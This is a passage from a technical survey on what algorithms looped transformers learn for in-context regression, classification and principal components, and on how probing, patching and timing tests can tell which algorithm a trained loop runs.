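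With training variances of 1 and 8 and two loops, Xue and colleagues' formulas give $c \approx 0.40$ and a step of about 0.56. These values fit both training variances exactly. At a variance of 4.5, the model multiplies the error by −1.53, as the separate layers do, because only one quadratic equals 1 at $s = 0$ and vanishes at 1 and 8. The solution is also unstable, since on a prompt with $s = 1$ a third loop would turn the exact answer into one that is 34% too large. With more loops in training, $c$ moves towards 1 and the model comes closer to gradient descent, as section 4 described.

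### What the experiments tested

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained restricted linear models on prompts with 20 examples in ten dimensions. The covariance was always $sI$, and in the experiments on depth they drew $s$ uniformly between 1 and κ, for κ of 2, 4 and 8. Larger κ required more layers or loops, as the theory predicts, and $L$ loops did almost as well as $L$ separate layers even at κ = 8.

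This experiment is a weak test of the difference between κ and √κ. At κ = 8, the worst-case calculation gives 19 loops versus 8 layers, but the experiment measured the average loss, and the hardest prompts contribute only part of that. The gap would be much easier to see at κ = 100.

In the robustness experiments, $s$ took 2, 5 or 9 evenly spaced values between 1 and 8 during training, and the test values deviated from these by up to 0.5. The looped model was more robust in all three cases, most clearly with two training values. With nine training values, its error hardly changed as the deviation grew, but those values are only 0.875 apart, so shifting them by up to 0.5 produces little that is new.

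With two training values, the test prompts had $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5 or between 7.5 and 8.5, so none were near the middle of the gap. On these prompts, two separate layers with steps 1 and 1/8 would do better than the loop with step 2/9, leaving at most 47% of the error where the loop leaves up to 79%. Adding a third layer with step 1 reverses this, because the error at $s = 8.5$ then grows to 3.5 times its starting value. The experiment therefore supports the claim that deeper unlooped models are sensitive to small shifts, but it gives little evidence about how they behave far from the training values.

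If the inputs were random draws, the covariance within each prompt also varied. With two examples per dimension, as in section 1, its eigenvalues would range from about $0.09s$ to $2.9s$, a much larger spread than the deviations in the test. The theorems ignore this variation and assume that the model trains on exact covariances. The looped model still performed better, which suggests that its advantage does not depend on that assumption.

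### Stopping early

A fixed number of loops wastes computation on easy prompts. At κ = 100, with the best single step size, a prompt with covariance $25\,I$ reaches 1% error after seven loops, while one with covariance $I$ needs 231. Looped gradient descent can stop early because each loop reduces the error on any prompt where it converges. With Chebyshev steps, the error may rise sharply before it falls, so an intermediate layer may give a worse prediction than the one before it.

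Gatmiry and colleagues connect this steady behaviour to weight sharing. They prove that if a restricted model's loss changes in only one direction as depth increases, for every possible covariance, then all its layers must have the same preconditioner. If two layers had different steps, one could scale a prompt so that the shorter step reduces the error and the longer step overshoots and increases it.

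The theorem treats the loss as monotone whether it steadily rises or steadily falls. It must include both cases because any fixed positive step diverges once the covariance is large enough. Requiring a monotone loss for *every* covariance is also a very strong condition. For prompts with eigenvalues between 1 and 8, two layers with steps of 0.1 and 0.2 both reduce the error every time, although their weights differ.

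To decide when to stop, the model can use the residuals in the label row. Let $r_t$ be the vector of residuals after $t$ loops. Since $r_t = X^\top(w^* - w_t)$, the error on the query satisfies

$$\big|(w^* - w_t)^\top x_q\big| \le \|r_t\| \sqrt{x_q^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} x_q}.$$

The loop can stop once the right-hand side falls below the acceptable error. In the one-dimensional example from section 2, the residuals after three loops are 0.25 and 0.5, with a norm of 0.559. Multiplying this norm by the square root, $3/\sqrt5 \approx 1.342$, gives a bound of 0.75, which is exactly the distance between the prediction of 5.25 and the right answer of 6. To get within 0.1, the loop would have to run six times.

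Computing the square root exactly requires inverting $XX^\top$, which gradient descent is meant to avoid. But if the smallest possible eigenvalue of $XX^\top$ is known, dividing the length of $x_q$ by the square root of that eigenvalue gives an upper bound. Using this bound makes the rule stop somewhat later than necessary.

Looped language models have no label row that holds their remaining error, so they need another signal for when to stop. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* finds that the hidden state and the output need not settle together. It recommends deciding when to stop by how much the output changes from loop to loop, rather than by whether the hidden state has settled, unless training has made the two settle together. Drawing the number of loops at random between two and four during training did this.

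## Can loops learn algorithms other than gradient descent?

Yes, trained loops have learned a variant of gradient descent that rewrites the inputs as it goes, a normalized form of gradient descent for classification, and the power method, which finds the direction along which data vary most. A loop could also run Newton's iteration, which needs far fewer passes than gradient descent on difficult regression prompts. There is fairly good evidence that training finds something like it, but that evidence comes from unlooped transformers.

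### Newton's iteration

Least squares needs the inverse of the prompt's covariance $\hat\Sigma$. Newton's iteration approximates this inverse using only multiplication and subtraction. It starts from a guess $M_0$ and repeats

$$M_{j+1} = 2M_j - M_j\hat\Sigma M_j.$$

The weight estimate after $j$ iterations is $M_j \cdot \frac{1}{n}Xy$. To see why the guesses improve, multiply the update by $\hat\Sigma$ and subtract it from the identity:

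$$I - M_{j+1}\hat\Sigma = (I - M_j\hat\Sigma)^2.$$

Each iteration squares the error, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits once the error is small. Mathematicians call methods with this property second-order.

In the one-dimensional example from section 2, the mean squared input was 2.5, so the inverse is 0.4, and the right prediction was 6. Starting from $M_0 = 0.2$ gives:

| Newton iterations | $M_j$ | Prediction | Gradient steps with the same result |
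|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 5.625 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3984 | 5.977 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.39999 | 5.9999 | 16 |

The last column holds in any number of dimensions. After $t$ gradient steps with preconditioner $A$, the error is $(I - A\hat\Sigma)^t w^*$. After $j$ Newton iterations started from $M_0 = A$, the error is $(I - A\hat\Sigma)^{2^j} w^*$, so $j$ iterations give the same estimate as $2^j$ gradient steps. At κ = 100, the loop in section 5 needed 231 gradient steps to bring the error below 1%, while Newton's method needs only eight iterations.

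The difference comes from the powers of $\hat\Sigma$ each method produces. Each gradient step multiplies by $\hat\Sigma$ once more, so $k$ steps reach powers of order $k$. A Newton iteration multiplies $M_j$ by itself. If $M_0$ is a multiple of the identity, the highest power of $\hat\Sigma$ is 1 in $M_1$, 3 in $M_2$, 7 in $M_3$, and $2^k - 1$ in $M_k$. The restricted loops of section 5 cannot do this because they change only the label row and have nowhere to store $M_j$.

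### Building Newton's iteration into a loop

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, solve the storage problem by keeping two vectors in each column, the input $x_i$ and the product $M_j x_i$. The score between columns $t$ and $i$ is $x_t^\top M_j x_i$, and it weights the vector $M_j x_i$ from column $i$. The weighted sum over the examples, suitably scaled, is $M_j\hat\Sigma M_j x_t$. Attention subtracts half of this from $M_j x_t$, and the feed-forward network doubles the result, completing one iteration.

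For $k$ iterations the construction needs $k + 8$ layers. Three set up $M_0$, $k$ perform one iteration each, and five turn $M_k$ into a prediction. The $k$ middle layers have the same weights, so one looped layer can replace them. In this part of their work, Fu and colleagues set every weight by hand instead of training the model. They also used attention with a ReLU in place of the softmax and let every token attend to every other.

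Earlier hand-built loops needed 13 layers per Newton iteration. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) reduce this to two layers of linear attention, or one if the matrix is symmetric, as $\hat\Sigma$ is. They point out that the speed requires more memory. Their Newton construction needs tokens about four times as wide as the inputs, whereas gradient descent can update its estimate without storing any matrix.

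### What trained unlooped models resemble

Fu and colleagues then asked which algorithm a transformer learns in training. They trained an unlooped 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on the task from section 1, with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. They fixed no weights in advance, and the loss measured only the accuracy of the model's predictions.

To compare the layers with known algorithms, they froze the trained model and fitted a new linear readout to each layer's hidden states to get predictions from that layer. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton iterations, or of gradient steps, whose prediction errors had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors. The similarity was 0.991 for Newton's iteration and 0.957 for gradient descent, where 1 means the errors point in the same direction.

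Both scores are high, which is unsurprising because the two methods are closely related. The rate of progress across layers is stronger evidence. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by roughly three Newton iterations, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

Fu and colleagues found similar results on a harder version of the task. They gave half the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and chose new directions for each prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could help. The transformer's predictions still matched those of 21 Newton iterations, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

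These comparisons don't single out Newton's iteration. BFGS, another method that builds up an estimate of the inverse, also kept pace with the layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. Nor does their construction explain the trained network, since it performs one iteration per layer and the trained layers advanced by about three. (Section 7 describes tests that can identify an algorithm more precisely.)

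It is also doubtful that the result carries over to loops. On the same task, Yang and colleagues' looped layer needed about 20 passes to match an eight-layer unlooped model (section 4). A loop that gained three Newton iterations per pass should have needed far fewer. Counting steps per pass can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues trained one of their path-following models with six loops for an eight-step path, so the model could not have completed the path at a fixed pace of one step per loop.

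Giannou and colleagues tested simpler unlooped models, with one to six layers of linear attention, on 50 examples in ten dimensions. The trained models' predictions fell between those of Newton's iteration and a third-order version that cubes the error at each iteration. They explain this by comparing the highest power of a matrix that each method can reach. Each layer can triple the highest power (see section 5), so two layers can reach the ninth power, while two Newton iterations reach the seventh and two third-order iterations reach the seventeenth. With six layers or iterations, the highest powers are 729 for the model, 127 for Newton's iteration and 1,457 for the third-order version. The highest power limits what the model could compute, but it doesn't show that the model computes a polynomial of Newton's type.

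The models clearly departed from Newton's method on queries outside the training range. Giannou and colleagues varied one coordinate of the query and plotted the prediction. For Newton's iteration, as for any linear predictor, the plot is a straight line. The models' plots were close to straight within the training range but not outside it. This is probably because their attention has no mask, so the query helps compute its own update and the prediction can depend on higher powers of the query. Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector, made deeper models trainable and improved predictions within the training range. Outside it, models with five layers did better than those with seven, ten or twelve.

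### GD++, which also changes the inputs

The earliest trained loop in this literature ran an algorithm other than plain gradient descent. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) trained a single layer of linear attention, applying it twice to each prompt during training. They computed the loss only on the final prediction for the query and let all attention weights change.

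The model predicted better than two steps of gradient descent with a tuned step size. Its behaviour matched GD++, the variant from section 2 that also multiplies each input by $I - \gamma XX^\top$ to lower the condition number for the next pass. Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ from the trained weights and found it was 0.099 for prompts with 25 examples. The eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 prompts. One pass with that $\gamma$ narrows the range to between 0.095 and 1.5, which reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to about 16.

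The looped model matches GD++ in its weights as well as its predictions. Averaging its trained weights with hand-set GD++ weights, after correcting for scale, did not hurt its performance. An unlooped five-layer model also behaved almost exactly like GD++ with a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, but the same averaging raised its loss.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, argue that the same update is closer to Newton's iteration. They trained unlooped linear-attention models to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case, and computed the loss only on the missing entries. After pruning and rounding, each layer's weights could be described by three numbers, and the resulting formula reproduced the hidden states with a mean squared error below 0.0006.

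Lutz and colleagues prove that this procedure needs a number of iterations proportional to log κ, after which its error falls as fast as that of Newton's method. Each iteration makes the data's eigenvalues more equal, and once their spread is small enough, it shrinks quadratically. The proof requires every iteration to adjust its step to the current largest eigenvalue. Separate layers can do this approximately, because each can learn the typical scale of its inputs.

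A plain loop can't make that adjustment, because its weights stay the same while the inputs keep shrinking. In the example from section 2, the eigenvalues were 1 and 0.1, and each pass changed an eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1 - 0.3\lambda)^2$. With fixed weights, three passes reduce the condition number from 10 to 5.2, 4.0 and then 3.4. Rescaling the step each time reduces it to 5.2, 2.9 and then 1.8. After many loops with fixed weights, the inputs are so small that the label updates nearly stop. The error then falls only as a power of the number of loops, so plain gradient descent, whose error falls exponentially, eventually overtakes it. Von Oswald and colleagues' model ran for two passes, too few for this to matter. GD++ works well in a short loop, but a model that has learned it may gain little from extra loops at test time.

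### Normalized gradient descent for classification

Section 3 described how a softmax layer trained to imitate gradient descent on a classification problem learned to divide the gradient by the current loss. The underlying theorem by Zhang and Cao (May 2026) concerns prompts whose labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1, according to which side of a hidden plane the input lies on. The model has to output a vector $\theta$ perpendicular to that plane, and the loss on the examples is

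$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-y_i\,\theta^\top x_i}.$$

Each example's column holds $y_i x_i$, and a further column holds the current estimate of $\theta$. Zhang and Cao give weights with which every softmax layer performs exactly

$$\theta_{l+1} = \theta_l - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)}{\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)}.$$

The equality holds for any set of examples and requires only one attention head. Every layer can use the same weights, so the construction works as a loop.

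Dividing by the loss matters because the predicted classes depend only on the direction of $\theta$, and plain gradient descent slows down as $\theta$ grows. With a single example $y x = 1$ and a step size of 1, normalized gradient descent moves $\theta$ from 0 to 100 in 100 steps, while plain gradient descent reaches only about 4.6 because its gradient shrinks along with the loss. With several examples, both methods turn towards the separating plane with the widest margin. With $L$ loops, the bound on the remaining error falls roughly as $1/L$ for the normalized version, but only as $\log\log L/\log L$ for plain gradient descent.

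The convergence proof mentioned in section 3 covers only the single layer, trained to match a gradient step from a random vector of length 1. Both weight matrices start at zero and all their entries are trainable, but symmetry keeps most entries at zero, leaving two numbers to learn. One approaches a value near 1. The other, which sets the step size, approaches a value near $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\alpha$ is the target's step size and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs.

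The extra factor, $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, is typically close to the loss at a random vector of length 1, so it nearly cancels the division by the loss. On training prompts, the layer's step is therefore almost the same as the plain gradient step it should copy, and data from single steps could hardly have shown which algorithm it had learned. Normalized and plain gradient descent differ noticeably only when the layer runs repeatedly and the loss falls far below its usual training value. In tests with 500 examples and several unfamiliar input distributions, the looped layer stayed close to normalized gradient descent and outperformed plain gradient descent.

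When the model in section 4 was trained from scratch, with 60 examples in 20 dimensions, the loop was present throughout training. The 20-loop model learned the required weight structure without a gradient-descent target, though no proof covers this case. Zhang and Cao also tried 5 and 10 loops, and found that more loops gave a lower loss and faster training.

However, the training signal was richer than in the regression experiments. The target was the hidden vector $\theta^*$, which supplies 20 numbers per prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues' looped model was trained only on the correct outputs. The layout also reserves a place for an estimate of $\theta$, so the model did not have to learn where to store it. The experiment shows that a model can learn the update without being trained on any of its steps, but it leaves open whether training on the labels of new inputs would be enough to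 learn it.

Giannou and colleagues also trained unlooped models for classification, using 26 examples in five dimensions. The models learned to output the solution that Newton's method, a second-order method, finds for a similar loss. Their hand-built model needs at least 11 layers for each Newton step, but the trained models reached comparable losses with far fewer layers.

### The power method

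The third algorithm solves a problem without labels. Given data points as the columns of $X$, the task is to find their leading principal component, the direction along which $XX^\top$ has its largest eigenvalue. The power method starts from a random vector $v$ and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{XX^\top v}{\|XX^\top v\|}.$$

Suppose the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and $v$ starts with equal components along the two eigenvectors. Each multiplication triples the first component and leaves the second unchanged, so their ratio grows from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27. Dividing $v$ by its length after each multiplication keeps it from growing. In general, each iteration multiplies the relative size of the unwanted part by $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, the second-largest eigenvalue divided by the largest.

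*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (June 2026) studies linear attention followed by layer normalization, which here divides each column by its length. After training, one loop computes

$$v \leftarrow \frac{(I + \rho XX^\top)\,v}{\|(I + \rho XX^\top)\,v\|},$$

where $\rho$ is the product of two learned weights. The $I$ is there because a layer adds its update to the old hidden state. It slows the method down, since each loop now multiplies the unwanted part by $(1 + \rho\lambda_2)/(1 + \rho\lambda_1)$. With eigenvalues 3 and 1, this factor is 0.5 at $\rho = 1$ and 0.35 at $\rho = 10$, and it approaches 1/3, the power method's own factor, as $\rho$ grows.

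The paper proves that $\rho$ grows without limit during training, so the layer approaches the power method but never reaches it exactly. In the main theorem, the layer is looped from the start of training, and the loss measures only how far the final vector lies from the leading direction. A second theorem covers the set-up from section 3, in which a single layer learned to reproduce one iteration of the power method and was looped only at test time. The error in that set-up fell exponentially over up to 25 loops.

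Without layer normalization, a large $\rho$ would make the output much too long to match the target, so training settles on a finite value. For one of the paper's two targets, the formula gives $\rho \approx 0.66$ with 16 dimensions and 32 points. If the two largest eigenvalues are 5 and 4, the unwanted part then shrinks to 1.6% of its original relative size in 25 loops, compared with 0.4% for the power method. Further training doesn't close this gap.

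The paper calls its result an "algorithmic implicit bias" because training selects the power method from the many procedures that can find a principal component. But the starting point and the data narrow that choice. All the weights are trainable, but one block starts as the identity and all others start at zero. The data distribution looks the same from every direction, and this symmetry keeps the unneeded weights at zero throughout training. Only $\rho$ can affect the output, and every positive $\rho$ gives some version of the power method. The experiments use the same starting point, so they don't test whether a loop with random initial weights would also find the power method.

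## How can one tell that a trained loop is running an algorithm?

Different procedures can give the same answers, so correct answers alone don't show which procedure a trained loop is running. For example, on any circle of 16 nodes, one can reach the node 12 steps ahead of a given start by walking 12 steps forward or 4 steps back. *Inside the Loop* (October 2026) trained looped transformers on this task and probed the hidden states of one model to see which route it took. The probes could read all twelve nodes of the forward route but did poorly on the nodes of the backward route, which showed that the model was taking the longer route.

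Regression has the same problem, and as section 1 described, sharing weights does not force every loop to perform the same operation.

Researchers have tried to identify the procedure by reading a model's weights, running it for more loops, measuring how quickly its answers settle, decoding its intermediate states and altering those states. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from discrete tasks such as following paths or adding binary numbers, where each intermediate step has one correct value and researchers know what to look for. In regression, the correct intermediate estimate depends on the algorithm and its step size, which researchers are still trying to identify.

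### Reading the weights

If the block is simple enough, multiplying out its weights gives a formula for what each loop does to any input. This is the strongest test because it rules out every other algorithm. It works for the linear-attention models of sections 2 and 3, and for the model that learned the power method, whose trained matrices contain only two multiples of the identity.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (October 2026) does this for a task on graphs. The model receives a graph with $N$ vertices and has to decide, for every pair, whether some path connects them. The input is a matrix $P$ that links each vertex to itself and its neighbours, and multiplying $P$ by itself spreads this information further along the edges. The paper proves that, from a symmetric starting point, training leaves only one number $\gamma$ that matters. After $t$ loops the hidden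 state is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\big(P^{3^t} - E\big),$$

where every entry of $E$ is $1/N$. With $\gamma = 1$, each loop cubes the matrix, so $t$ loops carry information across up to $3^t$ edges. Training generally settles on a $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which mixes in a little of $E$, a matrix in which all vertices look equally connected.

A standard block has softmax attention, feed-forward layers and normalization, and nobody can reduce those to a line of algebra. Researchers also learn less from reading the weights when they have fixed most of them before training. In Gatmiry and colleagues' model from section 3, the weights show only which preconditioner the model learned.

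### Running more loops

One test is to run the model for more loops than it had in training. If its answers keep improving well past that number, it is unlikely to have learned a computation that works only for that number. Gatmiry and colleagues' regression models kept improving well past theirs.

But a model that gets worse with more loops may still be running an algorithm. The connectivity model is an example. The researchers trained it with three loops on graphs made of eight separate 4-vertex paths, then tested it on two separate 16-vertex paths. With six loops it classified every pair of vertices correctly. With too few loops it missed connections, and with too many it reported connections between the two paths.

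The formula shows why. For these training graphs, the best $\gamma$ is about 0.999983. After three loops, its power in the formula is 0.9998, so the difference from 1 barely affects the training loss. But the exponent roughly triples with each loop, so the power falls to 0.61 after ten loops and 0.22 after eleven. The model starts to connect the two paths once the power drops below a third. The paper's bounds guarantee correct answers from 6 to 10 loops in this case. Training with more loops brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens this range.

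Gradient descent does not have this weakness on a well-conditioned problem with a suitable step size, because more steps never hurt. A slightly wrong preconditioner changes how fast the loop converges but not where it ends up, whereas a slightly wrong $\gamma$ eventually erases the graph. On noiseless prompts of this kind, exact gradient descent would keep improving to the limits of numerical precision. Checking whether a trained loop does the same is a stricter test, and the standard block in section 4 fails it.

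The training signal also affects what a model does in extra loops. Wu and colleagues (September 2026) trained five pairs of models to walk eight steps through a graph in eight loops. In each pair, one model received feedback only on its final answer and the other after every loop. When they ran a ninth loop, the models with feedback only on the final answer mostly kept that answer, while the others moved to the next node. Both behaviours fit an iterative procedure, with the first including a rule for stopping.

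#### Differences between training runs

A result from one trained model may not hold for another, even with the same architecture and data. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (June 2026) trained looped models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, repeating each set-up with 32 random seeds. Accuracy on the training lengths was similar across runs. On numbers of 20 to 60 digits, some runs stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others failed almost as soon as the numbers exceeded those lengths.

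Models trained with 20 loops for every input averaged 34% accuracy on the longer numbers, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs. Unlooped models varied by less than one point, but they failed on long inputs much more consistently. The 34% comes from lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the model gave it at *any* loop count the researchers tried. Stopping at loop 20, as in training, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Many models answered correctly only within a narrow range of loop counts.

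The researchers suspect that when input length determines the loop count, training can produce a computation tuned to one stopping time. In a second set-up, where the loop count equalled the number of digits, they randomly shifted the count by up to five. This reduced the variation between runs, and the number of points lost by stopping at the prescribed loop fell from 7.8 to 1.3.

However, stability did not guarantee a better algorithm. On a task that only required copying the input, a learned stopping rule gave the most consistent runs but the lowest accuracy on long inputs (43%, compared with 69% for the fixed link).

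#### When a loop can run indefinitely

Labovich (April 2026) studies what allows a looped model to run for hundreds of loops without getting worse. Input injection (section 4) helps, and so does normalizing each loop's output, because normalization shrinks small disturbances around the fixed point.

Labovich tested this on chess puzzles, sudoku and prefix sums (the running parity of a string of bits), choosing the best models by their accuracy on hard problems after 500 loops. Without injection, every model scored zero on prefix sums, where the training strings had 32 bits and the test strings had 512. A fixed set of end states learned for short strings is little use for long ones. Among the models with injection, the best normalized one beat the best unnormalized one by 13 points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. In the normalized sudoku models, every converged state was stable against small disturbances.

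Labovich treats these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, since some models that meet them still do badly on hard problems. Finding a stable fixed point also gives little evidence about which algorithm reaches it, because gradient descent and Newton's iteration have the same fixed point in regression and both are stable there.

### Timing how quickly answers settle

The number of loops a model needs gives evidence of how it reaches its answer. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the first loop after which a model's answer stops changing, and how this number grows with the length of the input.

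The main task is to combine a list of operations, such as ways of reordering four objects. For each position in the list, the model has to name the combined effect of all operations up to that point. A serial method works through the list in order, so the number of loops grows in proportion to the list's length. A parallel method combines neighbours, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so it needs only one more round when the list doubles. Some of these tasks also have shortcuts that take a fixed number of steps at any length. Depending on the method, a plot of the loops needed to settle on an answer against list length should therefore be a rising straight line, a logarithmic curve or a flat line.

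They checked the measure on a simpler task, a version of parity in which the model sees one new token per loop and has to work serially. The settling time grew by exactly one loop per token.

In models that could see the whole list from the start, the solved part also grew from left to right at a steady pace. That pace depended on the number of loops available in training. For reorderings of four objects, the medians were:

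| Loops in training for a list of length $n$ | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4.00 |

The models worked only about as fast as the loop budget required. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also took models that solved one position per loop and trained them further with fewer loops. On a harder task, which uses 60 of the reorderings of five objects, the speed doubled in all four attempts. The "one loop, one step" pattern therefore comes from training pressure, not from recurrence alone. Parity models were an exception, since they never slowed to less than about one position per loop, however many loops they had. This is probably because combining two bits is so easy that going slower would save nothing.

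Weight sharing affects whether a model learns the serial method. Among models with 12 layer passes and the same number of parameters, those with a single shared set of weights learned the harder task, while those with three or more separate sets did not.

The same work explains why two popular tests reveal little about the algorithm. One test skips a loop to see if the answer changes, and the other measures how similar successive loops are. Once a model has reached a fixed point, another loop changes nothing, so skipping one doesn't affect the answer and all later loops look alike. If the loop has no counter, skipping a loop is the same as running one fewer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained 64 models whose accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. In all 50 models that solved enough examples to test, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong. Informative measurements have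 to come from the early loops, before the state settles.

The number of loops needed could also distinguish algorithms in regression, with the smallest eigenvalue of the preconditioned covariance $A\hat\Sigma$ replacing the length of the list as the measure of difficulty. If that eigenvalue is 0.1, gradient descent needs 44 loops to bring the error in the corresponding direction below 1%, and Newton's iteration started from the same preconditioner needs 6. Halving the eigenvalue to 0.05 about doubles the number for gradient descent, to 90, but adds only one loop for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues' comparison in section 6 used differences in convergence speed in a similar way, but on an unlooped model.

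Timing can't distinguish between algorithms that slow down at the same rate, such as gradient descent with two different preconditioners. It also shows only when the output stops changing, which may be some time after the model has finished the computation.

### Decoding the intermediate states

If a model follows a path step by step, its hidden states should contain the nodes along the way. *Inside the Loop* trained models on questions of up to 15 steps, with feedback only on the output after the last loop. The researchers then trained a probe for every layer pass and every step, and subtracted the score of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. On questions that required eight steps, they found:

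- A four-layer block with eight loops reached about one new node per loop in all three runs they examined. It needed two loops for the first node and later made up the time by reaching two nodes in one loop.
- A two-layer block with 16 loops also advanced about one node per loop in two of three runs. It finished by loop 12 and made no further progress in the spare loops.
- An eight-layer block with only four loops reached several nodes per loop.

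This agrees with the finding that the loop budget determines how quickly the model works through the steps. An unlooped 32-layer model learned the task only with a lower learning rate or extra feedback on its middle layers. When it was trained with the lower rate, almost nothing could be read by probes from the first 25 layers on four-step questions. The intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable in quick succession near the end, so two models with equally good answers had computed them very differently.

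Probes can mislead in both directions. In one run, the 16-loop model answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly, although no probe could reliably read steps 2 to 7 from its states. The model may have used another method, or the same method in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The states can also contain information that the model no longer uses. In the eight-loop model, a node stayed readable for about two loops after the walk had passed it.

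The researchers also stopped the loop early and applied the model's own output layer to see what the model would output at that point. In one eight-loop run, the output followed the walk, and the probability of the correct node rose from 53% at step 4 to 100% at step 7. But this worked in only one run per loop budget. In the other runs, the output layer produced only the final answer.

Decoding is harder in regression because successive estimates resemble one another. If the inputs in a prompt vary equally in all directions and the step size is a single number, every gradient descent estimate is a multiple of the hidden vector $w^*$. A probe that can read the first estimate can then read all the others after rescaling. A useful test therefore needs inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. For example, if the input covariance has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and the step size is 0.5,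 three gradient steps recover 88% of $w^*$ in one direction and only 14% in the other. A model that runs gradient descent should show this uneven recovery in its early loops. The probes in section 4 could not detect this pattern because they looked only for the final solution and the first gradient direction.

### Changing the intermediate states

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information a probe can read. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies part of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the second run's answer changes as it would under the proposed algorithm, the model uses that part of the state to compute its answer.

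*Inside the Loop* used pairs of prompts with the same circle but different starting nodes. After a given loop, the researchers copied the model's state from one prompt (the donor) to the other (the receiver), at the positions where the model produces its answer. In two of the three runs shown, the receiver gave the donor's answer every time when the state was copied after the second loop or later. In the third run, this happened only from the sixth loop on. An untrained model gave neither prompt's answer. The trained models therefore rely on these states.

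A harder version of the test used two different circles with the same starting node. If the state held only the current node, the receiver should have continued from the donor's node along its own circle. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs with the eight-loop model, and in at most 19% of cases in that run. The state seems to hold more than the current node, perhaps including information about the donor's circle, though the mixture may instead be too unlike anything in the training data. The first experiment shows that the state matters, but not that each loop simply looks up the next node.

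*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists such unfamiliar hidden states among the main risks of patching. Another is that the copied state carries several correlated quantities, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The book recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

Wu and colleagues isolated a smaller part of the mechanism. They took a model that walks eight steps in six loops, froze its weights and trained small linear maps to adjust the hidden state before one additional loop. With one map, that loop advanced one node in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced two nodes in 98.2%.

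Wu and colleagues then copied only the attention patterns, which determine where each token reads from, and left the content unchanged. Using the patterns from the two-step run in the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 66%. The reverse exchange raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 79%. These figures are averages over three models, which they selected because the models used both speeds. The attention pattern accounts for much, but not all, of the choice between the operations.

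Patching can also reveal how a model stores its results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took answers that a model had already worked out and replaced them with answers from another input. A model trained on reorderings of four objects kept nearly all the substituted answers, while a model trained on the harder task with five objects restored 99% of its original ones. Both models solved their lists from left to right, so their timing and answers would not have revealed this difference.

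### Which tests have regression models passed?

The evidence for trained loops on regression is uneven:

| Test | What a pass rules out | Result for looped regression models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | All other algorithms, if the block has a simple formula | Passed with linear attention, not done for standard blocks |
| Running more loops | A computation that works only at the trained loop count | Passed with linear attention; the standard block stays stable but stops improving |
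| Timing | Algorithms that slow down differently on hard prompts | Apparently not tried on a single trained loop |
| Decoding | A model with no usable estimate before the end | The solution becomes easier to read with each loop; nobody seems to have decoded the separate gradient steps |
| Patching | Intermediate states that the model does not use | Apparently not tried |

The strongest evidence that a trained loop runs an algorithm comes from von Oswald and colleagues' two-loop model (section 6), whose freely trained weights matched GD++. In a simple linear model like this, the weights already show whether it runs the algorithm, and patching would add little. The weights of a standard block can't show this, and the evidence there is limited to accuracy, stability and probes.

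The closest thing to a patching experiment on regression used unlooped transformers. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) examined 25 models that had to infer a hidden slope $w$ from examples. The researchers estimated how the hidden states depend on $w$, then altered the states to represent a different slope. This changed the predictions as intended in 4 models, partly worked in 5, and failed in 16. Even a success shows only that the model uses a stored slope, not how it found that slope.

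One could test for gradient descent itself by interrupting the loop halfway and copying only the residuals from one run, the donor, into another, the receiver. For the loop from section 2, we can calculate the exact result. Its one-dimensional example serves as the receiver, with inputs 1 and 2, a query of 3 and a hidden weight of 2. The donor has the same inputs and query but a hidden weight of 4. After one loop, the receiver has residuals of 1 and 2 and predicts 3, while the donor has residuals of 2 and 4 and predicts 6. After the copy, further loops add the 6 that the donor was still missing to the receiver's 3. The prediction therefore approaches 9, whereas the correct answer is 6 for the receiver and 12 for the donor.

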